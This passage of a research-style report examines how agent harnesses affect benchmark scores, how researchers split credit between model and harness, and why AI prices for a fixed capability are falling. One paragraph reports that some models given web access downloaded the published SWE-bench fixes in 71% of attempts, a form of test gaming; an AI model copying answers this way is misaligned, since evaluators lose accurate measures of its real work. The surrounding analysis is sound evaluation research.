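METR was checking its own method, so it also looked for faults that might have lowered the commercial harnesses' scores. It found that the scoring software had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces, and rescored them. It suspected that Claude Code had run out of tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

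METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may suit Codex better, though it doubted that using this version would more than double the time horizon. Claude Code and Codex are designed for a person to check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run without one. GPT-5 often ended its work in Codex by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

A small difference in score between two harnesses is hard to interpret without knowing how much the score varies when nothing changes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation by rerunning each model in the same harness. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and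 Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

At the median, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average across four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Claude Code's extra tools and instructions therefore brought almost no average gain over mini-SWE-agent's single tool.

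Some real effects don't show up in the averages. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could still explain the increase.

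With a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *SciWorkBench* (November 2026), a benchmark of scientific work, found the same kind of reversal between Claude Code and Codex, neither of which was consistently better across the four models that ran in both.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also found little difference between harnesses on long AI research tasks. It tested three models, each in Claude Code, OpenCode and its developer's own harness. When only the best of three attempts counted, no model's score varied by more than 0.035 between harnesses. The average of three attempts varied more, by up to 0.055 for the open model Kimi K2.7 Code, which suggests that some harnesses made that model more consistent. The ranking of the three models never changed.

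### Similar scores at different costs

In a study from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The pass rates were 48%, 50% and 50% with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. Each model's pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and Vats and Golev could not distinguish most of these differences from zero. The choice of harness can still affect how much a model costs to run.

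Token use differed much more. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens used, including those used in failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved. With Qwen, the result was 28,142 tokens per solved task in the Goose harness and 1,147,740 in OpenCode, about 40 times as many. The ratio was almost the same with MiniMax.

A factor of 40 is probably too high. For Goose with Qwen, the figures work out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or about 750 for each of 18 turns. A harness normally sends its instructions and the conversation so far with every turn. The instructions and tool descriptions alone take about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, the lightest of the harnesses that Liu and Han examined, and Goose is a much heavier program. So Goose's count may leave out text that the other harnesses include. Vats and Golev say differences in how tokens are counted are one likely cause of the gap, but they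 consider the ratio reliable because it compares totals. The other two harnesses report tokens the same way, and they differed by less than a factor of two.

A 40-fold difference in tokens does not mean a 40-fold difference in cost, because most of the text a coding agent sends repeats what it sent on the previous turn, and providers charge less for repeated text. Liu and Han calculated costs from list prices. With some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but with one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, it cost three to four times as much. For that model, the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, and Claude Code did not solve detectably more tasks.

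A harness that sends fewer tokens of instructions with each step can still use more tokens in total. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, 20 times as many as mini-SWE-agent. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

### The jump on CORE-Bench

METR found no advantage to running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, but on CORE-Bench that harness nearly doubled the model's score. In this benchmark, an agent has to reproduce specific results from a scientific paper using the paper's code and data. The benchmark's developers had tested every model in CORE-Agent, their own standard harness, so that the scores would be comparable. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes what happened after the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that Claude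 Code did much better.

Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent and 78% with Claude Code. After the developers corrected the grading, its score with Claude Code rose to 95%. The grading software had penalised tiny rounding differences and rejected some valid interpretations of unclear questions. The developers accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight such tasks and removed one task that nobody could reproduce because its dataset was no longer online.

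Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it another 17 points, to 95%. Only the 36-point increase is a fair comparison, because the 42% and 78% scores both used the old grading. Some of the original CORE-Agent answers might also have passed under the new rules.

The gain depended on the model:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
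| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |

The older Opus 4.1 looked better than Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 was far ahead in Claude Code. The benchmark's developers were unsure why. They suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but got in the way of a stronger one.

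### Why the effect varies so much

The size of the effect depends heavily on what the first harness lacks. On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to learn the rules by remembering what it has tried, but the Standard harness deletes much of what the model has worked out, so restoring that memory removes a severe handicap. METR's ReAct loop, by contrast, already lets the model run commands, see the results and try again, which is most of what a programming task requires. Claude Code can add little beyond different tools and a more elaborate prompt.

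Liu and Han found further evidence that many of these additions are redundant. They removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the command line. Each time, the number of tasks Opus 5 solved in the hardest set stayed within one of its usual total, evidently because the model could do the same work with the remaining tools.

A handicap in the software also lowers a score only if the model could otherwise have succeeded. Mini-SWE-agent has no compaction, so a long session ends when it exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. This happened in 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hardest tasks. But the model also failed most of those tasks in the other two harnesses, which do have compaction, so compaction would probably not have saved many of the 11 attempts.

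Results on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, fit this explanation less well. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared a ReAct loop with two harnesses that separate planning from action. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but among the Anthropic models, the most capable one gained the most from the added structure. A plain loop that is good enough for fixing bugs may therefore lower scores on questions that need more planning.

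Whether a harness feature handicaps a model also depends on the model's generation. Discarding private reasoning hurts a model that has learned to rely on it, but doesn't affect one that produces none. CORE-Agent seems to have suited Opus 4.1 and held back Opus 4.5. Its developers had chosen a single harness to make models comparable, assuming that all models would work about equally well in it. After the Claude Code result, they began to consider finding a suitable harness for each model, even though this would make it harder to tell how much of a higher score comes from the model.

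## Can a score be divided between the model and its harness?

Researchers divide the credit for a score by running several models in several harnesses and comparing how much each choice changes the results. If scores vary much more between models than between harnesses, most of the credit goes to the models. Several teams tried this in 2026. Some found that the model matters several times as much as the harness, and others found the reverse.

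### The four parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as finding a dose in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial across several websites. They ran every combination three times, each time with a different random seed, which came to 8,025 attempts. For each of four groups of tasks, they then split the average score of model m in harness h on run s into parts:

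y(m,h,s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,s)

- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α(m) is the model effect: the model's average over all harnesses and runs, minus μ.
- β(h) is the harness effect: the harness's average over all models and runs, minus μ.
- γ(m,h) is the interaction: the pair's average score minus μ + α(m) + β(h). It is positive if the harness suits this model better than it suits the others.
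- ε(m,h,s) is noise: the difference between a single run and the average for its pair.

Some effects are positive and others negative, so researchers square each one before adding them up over all the runs. When every model runs in every harness equally often, the sums of squares (SS) add up exactly:

SS(total) = SS(model) + SS(harness) + SS(interaction) + SS(noise)

Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variation. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and noise for 18%. But on questions about long patient histories, the harness alone accounted for 25%. On the planning tasks, which the systems rarely solved, noise accounted for 40% and the model for only 36%.

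Much of the harness effect came from whether the system gave an answer at all. Wang and colleagues could check this on two groups of tasks. On questions that every harness had answered, the harnesses' scores differed in most cases by only 0.02 to 0.06, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 0.54. With one model, a harness called ZeroClaw ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations.

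Some studies report a ratio instead of shares. They calculate the variance of each model's scores across harnesses and average it over the models to get the harness variance (HV). The model variance (MV) is the variance of each harness's scores across models, averaged over the harnesses. If HV ÷ MV is above 1, switching harness changes scores more than switching model does. The interaction counts towards both variances, so a large interaction pulls the ratio towards 1.

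### A grid small enough to work by hand

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, in all four harnesses that come with it. They used the same 15 retail tasks throughout and ran each combination once. Their scores correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Average |
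|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10.33 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 | 9.33 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9.67 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 |
| Average | 10.00 | 8.50 | 8.75 | 9.08 |

The overall average is 9.08 tasks. Sonnet's model effect is 10.00 − 9.08 = +0.92, and the few-shot harness's effect is 9.33 − 9.08 = +0.25. Adding both effects to the average gives a prediction of 10.25 tasks for Sonnet in the few-shot harness. Sonnet solved 11, so the remaining 0.75 is due to interaction and noise.

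Each model effect applies to four cells of the grid and each harness effect to three, so the sums of squares are

SS(model) = 4 × (0.92² + 0.58² + 0.33²) ≈ 5.2

SS(harness) = 3 × (1.25² + 0.25² + 0.58² + 2.08²) ≈ 18.9

The total is 26.9, which leaves 2.8. The harness therefore accounts for about 70% of the variation between cells, the model for 19%, and interaction and noise together for 11%. One run per cell is not enough to separate interaction from noise.

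Zhang, Motaali and colleagues report much smaller shares, 2.9% for the harness and 0.8% for the model, because they also count the variation between individual tasks. About 96% of the total variation lies within cells, and it includes real differences in difficulty between tasks as well as chance.

Noise is still a serious problem with only 15 tasks. When the team reran Sonnet in the tool-calling harness, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. That difference is as large as most of the gaps between models. Replacing 11 with 13 in the table lowers the harness's share to 65% and raises the model's to 25%.

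The team also compared each model's best and worst harness task by task. GPT-4o solved six tasks with tool-calling that it failed with react, and the reverse happened on two tasks. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time, and the results for the other two models were no more conclusive. All three models did worst with react, which is better evidence than any one comparison, although they were all tested on the same 15 tasks.

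The choice of harnesses matters even more than the noise. If we remove react, which did badly on these tasks, the harness's share falls from 70% to 21% and the model's rises from 19% to 56%. The original result therefore mostly reflects that one harness.

### Two large studies that disagree

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. HAL usually runs a model on each benchmark in two harnesses, a general one and one designed for that benchmark. Where the difference in price was largest, the specialised harness matched the general one's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

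To compare how much the model and the harness matter, they first predicted accuracy from only the benchmark and the price of a run, which explained 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. They call the work a first pass, and Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance.

In September 2026, Shi, Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They tested eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran in a shared harness, Terminus-2, and in its own maker's harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found that the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451, 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst harness. These figures come from all 54 benchmarks, not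 from Harbor-Index, the set of 82 hard tasks that the team selected from them.

The two studies could both be right. They differ in at least three ways that could change the answer, but how much each difference contributes can only be inferred, because nobody has varied them one at a time.

The first is that Gundlach, Brown and colleagues adjusted for price, while Shi and colleagues did not. Suppose an expensive model scores 70% and a cheap one 40%. A calculation that adjusts for price may attribute most of the 30-point gap to price rather than to the model. Without the adjustment, the full gap would count as a difference between models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues are therefore closer to asking which choice gets more out of each dollar. The adjustment also affects harnesses, since a harness that uses more tokens costs more to run.

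*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check by analysing a larger set of HAL results without adjusting for price. It found no sign that either models or harnesses varied more overall. Removing the price adjustment may have weakened the case for harnesses, but the paper also used a different statistical method and counted each effort setting as a separate model.

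The second difference is that most of HAL's harnesses appear on only one benchmark. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues allowed for the benchmark first, to avoid mistaking an easy benchmark for a good harness, but the comparison is probably still uneven. A harness that appears on one benchmark gets an effect fitted to that benchmark, whereas a model gets a single effect for all of them. If a model is excellent at programming and poor at browsing the web, its single effect will describe neither well, and the model will appear to explain less than it does.

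The third difference, and perhaps the most important, is which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues included models as different as GPT-5-nano and Claude Opus 4.6, but every harness in their study was a working general-purpose agent. HAL's harnesses differ more. Its general harness, for example, requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search.

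Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* how much this choice can affect the result. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and built three deliberately unequal harnesses. The weakest harness did not retry after errors or shorten long conversations, while the strongest checked every step and could return to an earlier state. On 100 programming tasks, changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. HV ÷ MV was 7.8.

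The 7.8 is a ratio of variances, which use squared distances, so it is not comparable with the 5.2 from Shi and colleagues. Its square root, about 2.8, is closer to a ratio of typical differences in points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 holds generally, and limit their argument to long tasks and closely matched models. A study of models with very different strengths therefore cannot refute their argument.

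The medical study directly tests how much the choice of models matters. On the questions about long patient histories, HV ÷ MV was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only the three that Wang and colleagues treat as their main ones. Leaving out two models reversed the conclusion, even though the tasks and harnesses were the same.

| Study | Models | Harnesses | Which varied more |
|---|---|---|---|
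| Shi and colleagues | 8, from small to leading | Terminus-2 and each maker's own | Models |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 open models | 5 general-purpose products | Models |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54, counting effort settings | 13, many for one benchmark | Neither |
| Gundlach, Brown and colleagues | 18 | General and specialised | Harnesses, after allowing for price |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 | 4 supplied with τ-bench | Harnesses, mostly because of one |
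| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 3 closely matched | 3 deliberately unequal | Harnesses |

A share of variation therefore describes only the models and harnesses in a study, and companies choose from different collections. For a company choosing among the three leading models, the harness may well be the more important choice, but a company deciding whether a small, cheap model will do should probably think about the model first.

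### Why interaction prevents a clean split

Even a perfect study of the right collection of models and harnesses may not be able to divide the credit between them. If model A scores 60% in harness X and 40% in harness Y, and model B does the opposite, both models average 50%, and so do both harnesses. The model effect and the harness effect are then zero, and the interaction between model and harness accounts for all the variation, so the question of which model is better has an answer only for a specific harness.

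Real results are less extreme. On HAL's science benchmark, the specialised harness made models cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, the benchmark of questions for general assistants, switching from the general harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. Hardy and colleagues estimate how well a ranking of models in one harness predicts the ranking in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their estimates run from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 still swapped places when the harness changed. These estimates are rough because HAL has only two or three harnesses per benchmark. The lowest could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.58.

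In the grid from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some leads were only half a point, so chance probably produced some of the reversals.

Wang and colleagues investigated where the interaction between model and harness comes from by building their own harness and removing one feature at a time. One feature kept a written plan in front of the model at every step. Without it, GPT-OSS-120B gave up much sooner on the browser tasks. Its median number of steps fell from 176.5 to 63, and its score fell from 0.18 to zero. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score stayed at 0.44 when the same feature was removed.

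Another experiment hid the tools behind a search function. After finding a tool, the model had to use it through a special command. Both models tended to call the tool by name instead, and the harness rejected the call. On the clinical calculations, Qwen recovered and got the same score, but used three times as many tokens. GPT-OSS scored lower on all four groups of tasks, though some of its losses were small enough to be due to chance. The problem was a mismatch between the models and the harness, and it could be described as a fault in either.

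A harness can also completely hide the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues examined their own benchmark, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, retries after errors, removes duplicates and submits the result. The original harness did nearly all of this itself. Seven models submitted identical data, and on the published leaderboard a script with no language model scored within a point of Kimi and Claude. When the team had the models do the work themselves and checked the data against the right answer, four of the seven scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored zero.

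Training can make a model work better with a particular harness. Cursor trained Composer 2 in simulated sessions of its own product, and OpenAI trains its models to build on earlier reasoning that its harness keeps. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could do the same with Claude and Claude Code, which might explain why Claude models did so well in that harness on CORE-Bench, but they say their data cannot demonstrate it. If a laboratory adjusts the model and harness to each other, part of the gain comes from the combination, and no calculation can assign it to either one alone.

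They also think such joint training would favour large laboratories, because an outside firm that sells a harness usually cannot afford to train a leading model to fit it. A new model might even perform worse in that firm's harness than the old one did. Joint training could also improve security, since a thief who stole only the weights or only the harness would get less than the full system.

### What to report, and for what purpose

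Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "Harness Card", a standard description of the software behind it. The card has seven headings:

- execution: where the agent runs, and its limits on steps and time
- tools: what the model can use, and how errors reach it
- context: what the model sees, and how the harness shortens or stores it
- scheduling: how the loop runs and when it retries
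- observability: what the harness records
- verification: how it checks the work
- governance: what the agent may do without permission

The card would show readers that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much the difference mattered. To address this, Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two kinds of test. A locked-harness test runs every model in one disclosed harness and gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness. A factorial test runs a grid of at least two models and two harnesses. They ask researchers who use a grid to publish HV, MV and their ratio, the number of times the ranking reverses, and a measure of the interaction between model and harness.

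A grid also needs repeated runs. With one run per cell, nobody could tell interaction from noise, which is also a problem with the τ-bench grid.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that someone choosing a product needs only the score of the whole system, but they object to leaderboards that present that score as a fact about the model.

Hardy and colleagues make the same distinction with a measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1 and shows how much of the variation in a ranking reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. On HAL's nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings of complete systems was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of the models alone, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Their formula for models shows why a longer test may not help:

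reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

The variance in scores comes from differences between models, interactions between models and tasks, interactions between models and harnesses, and remaining noise. Testing on more tasks reduces the effects of the model-task interaction and the noise, but only testing with more harnesses reduces the effect of the model-harness interaction. On the web-browsing benchmark, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to only 0.153. The gain would be at most about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

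For a general ranking of models, they recommend using a few tasks from each of many benchmarks. They project that 14 tasks from each of HAL's nine benchmarks would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000.

The right test therefore depends on what the reader wants to know:

| Purpose | What to run | Who recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | The model in the harness the customer will use | Gundlach, Brown and colleagues |
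| Comparing models under one set of conditions | Every model in one disclosed harness | Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Ranking models more generally | The same models in several harnesses | Hardy and colleagues; Zhang, Xu and colleagues |
| Finding the most a model can do | Several harnesses, keeping the best score | Gundlach, Brown and colleagues |

Working out how much of an upgrade came from the new model requires at least four scores, one for each combination of old or new model with old or new harness. ARC Prize's published scores for Sol and Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cover only three of these combinations, so they can't show how much the harness's effect depends on the model.

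## What does a falling price for the same capability show?

A lower price can make a new product possible even when models have gained no new abilities. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, for $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. For a million such questions a month, a firm would have paid about $300,000 at the old price and $400 at the new one. If the firm launched a product that relied on those answers in the summer of 2026, the lower price would be the likely reason, because a good enough model had existed since early 2025.

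Roodman and Bye find that, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the price of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. Some of that fall comes from better models, but chips have also become cheaper and companies may have accepted lower profits.

### The parts of a price

The price of one answer is the product of four numbers:

price = tokens × computation per token × cost of computation × markup

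- The number of tokens falls if a newer model needs fewer steps to reach the answer.
- Computation per token falls if a smaller model can do the work of a larger one, or if the model uses only part of its network for each token.
- The cost of computation falls when chips get cheaper, or when engineers keep the chips busier and store the weights in fewer bits.
- The markup falls when competitors force a company to accept less profit, or when its investors cover more of its losses.

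Better software for running models can't lower the price forever, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and a weight can't take up less than one bit. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that tuning this software could make a slapdash first version 20 times as efficient, and could still yield a gain of about 3x many months later.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that prices are falling partly because investors subsidise AI companies. A subsidy that covered a constant share of the cost would keep prices lower but wouldn't make them continue to fall, so subsidies help explain the trend only if that share has grown.

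### How a fall of 5x to 10x leaves 3x for algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the technical part. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, always taking the cheapest provider. Epoch AI had recorded how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks, so they could calculate what each benchmark cost to run. They then fitted an equation:

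log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the log-odds of a right answer. β₂ measures how the price of the same score changes over time. If time is in years, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

Gundlach and colleagues left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, since buyers have little reason to choose it. Among the remaining models, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified it fell by a factor of 4.7, but with only 13 data points, the 90% interval includes a price rise.

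To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open models only. The developer of a closed model can charge a high markup at first and cut it when a rival appears, but any company can download an open model and sell access to it, so sellers can't charge much more than the model costs to run. For open models, the price fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on AIME.

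Finally, they divided out the fall in hardware costs. They assumed that the same computing costs 30% less each year, which is a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43.

| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Price fall, open models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Left for algorithms | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Extra fall when closed models are included | 1.15x | 2.5x |

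The last three factors multiply to give the total in the first row. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the effect of competition from the gap between closed and open models. By this estimate, competition mattered little for the science questions but a great deal for the mathematics.

The adjustment for cheaper hardware contains a small error. The cited Epoch AI trend is 30% more performance per dollar each year, which lowers the cost by a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.5x for algorithms. The error matters less than the statistical uncertainty, since the 90% interval for the GPQA Diamond figure runs from 1.5x to 6.8x.

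The choice of models matters more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced. They explain that developers build many models for speed or for abilities the benchmark doesn't test. That is reasonable, but it means the 3x figure applies to the best-value models on a particular test, not to open models in general.

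Using open models removes the effect of competition only if the markup on them stayed about the same. If companies that host open models cut their margins in 2024 and 2025, competition accounts for some of the 3x. "Algorithms" here covers everything else left over, including better training data, smaller models and better software for running them.

### Small models that match older large ones

The price-based figure of 3x is close to a well-known estimate of yearly growth in training efficiency. Tadepalli treats this as agreement between two ways of measuring the same kind of progress, and gives the price-based figure half the weight in his own estimate. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence, because the price-based figure is about the cost of running a model and the other is about the cost of training it.

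Byrnes accepts the 3x figure for running costs and attributes most of it to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach scores that used to require models much more expensive to run.

He proposes this without measurements, but it fits the pattern of price falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 a year for the lowest. They suggest that possible reasons include distillation and more models that use only part of their network at a time.

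Falling markups would also lower the price of the same capability. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75x a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a capability no rival offers. Gundlach and colleagues saw a sign of this in the middle range of scores, where the price of closed models dropped suddenly and the price of open models did not. Developers rarely disclose their margins or how they trained their small models, so the data aren't enough to determine how much each factor contributes.

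### Cheaper tokens, longer tasks

Companies charge for models by the token, but customers want finished work. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for the same performance fell by more than 10x between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues think their estimates of the price decline are lower than Epoch AI's partly because they measured the price of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens that newer models write.

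Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs. Over a year, tokens become ten times cheaper, but the new agent uses ten times as many because it reads more files and runs more tests.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 million | 10 million |
| Cost per attempt | $10 | $10 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% |
| Cost per fixed bug | $20 | $12.50 |

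The price per token fell by 90% and the cost of a fixed bug fell by 37.5%, while the cost of an attempt did not change. If the success rate had stayed at 50%, a fixed bug would still cost $20. Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents did not succeed more often when they used more tokens.

The example also leaves out the discount on repeated text. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), repeated input made up about 90% of the tokens in one set of coding runs but only 27% of the cost. The model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost.

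Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work also involves retries and a person who approves the result. If each attempt by the AI costs $10 and a programmer spends $20 worth of time checking it, a 13-fold fall in the AI's price lowers the total from $30 to about $20.77, a saving of less than a third.

### The best results cost more

The price of any particular score has fallen, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose between 3x and 18x a year. Both can happen at once. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

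Some of the improvement in scores came from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 1.30 a year among the models with the best combinations of score and price, but by only 0.68 a year when cost was held constant. The difference was proportionally much smaller on AIME, where the log-odds rose by 2.6 a year, or 2.2 at a constant cost.

Buyers who don't need the best model can save a lot. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) calculated the cost of data-analysis tasks at October 2026 list prices. The average task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, an open model, a difference of about 150x.

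Redwood Research argues that although the cost per task is rising, AI is not getting more expensive relative to human labour, because the tasks are also getting longer. It estimates that the leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen. Epoch AI notes that harder tasks often need more steps, whichever model does them. A company that pays more per task than it did last year may just be giving its agent longer or harder tasks.

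### Why the price per task is so hard to measure

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured AI prices the way a national statistics agency might. Agencies usually track the price of each product over time, and by that method the price per token fell only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at about the same price, so tracking each model separately misses the improvement.

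Zhu therefore estimated every model's capability from 64 benchmarks and compared the prices of equally capable models in different months. The price per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. That is a 1.7x drop each year, far below Roodman and Bye's 13x. The estimates differ largely because Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a given score.

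The estimate also depends on which benchmarks define capability. When Zhu removed six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price fall shrank to about 30%. This happened because a price index depends on the gaps in measured capability between models as well as on their order, and removing the benchmarks changed those gaps.

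For the price per finished task, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The first version of the paper concluded that this price had stopped falling. Zhu has since withdrawn the claim, because the answer reverses with the time window:

| Months compared at once | Period covered | Yearly change | 95% interval, in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | April 2025 – July 2026 | Up 36% | −0.61 to +1.45 |
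| 7 | September 2025 – July 2026 | Up 120% | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| 13 | March 2026 – July 2026 | Down 38% | −1.45 to +0.62 |

A longer window needs more months of data before it gives its first result, so the 13-month version covers only the end of the period. The reversal could come from the length of the window or from the different months covered. It could also be chance, since every interval includes zero change.

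Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. If a model used fewer tokens after an update, the calculation wouldn't reflect that. Zhu's data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute the 13x estimate.

### What a lower price is evidence of

If a hosting company cuts the price of an open model, the weights have not changed, so the cut must come from cheaper hardware, better software for running the model, or a smaller profit margin. If a new small model matches an old large one, somebody has trained a more efficient model, which is technical progress even if the best models have not improved.

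Most of the measured fall in price comes when new models are released. Zhu found little change in the price of existing models, and Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a closed model's token prices changed. This suggests that cheaper AI comes mostly from better models, not from better use of old ones. But a company may wait for its next release to pass on savings from new chips or to cut its margin, so a new model's lower price can have several causes.

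A fall in the price of reaching a benchmark score can also overstate the savings on real work. According to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, Epoch AI acknowledges that labs may tune models for particular tests without improving them as much elsewhere.

Even a real price fall is weak evidence of how capable the best models are now. When a product becomes affordable because a small model has caught up, the same ability may have been available at a higher price for a year or more. Today's most expensive models are a better guide to what cheap products will do next year.

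## What do adoption and revenue reveal about capability?

Use of AI can grow while the models stay the same, for example when lower prices attract new users. Even so, companies often cite growth in use as a sign of how quickly AI is advancing. In Estonia, OpenAI and the government brought a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that more than 60% of teachers there use it every week. This rollout would have raised use even if the model had never improved.

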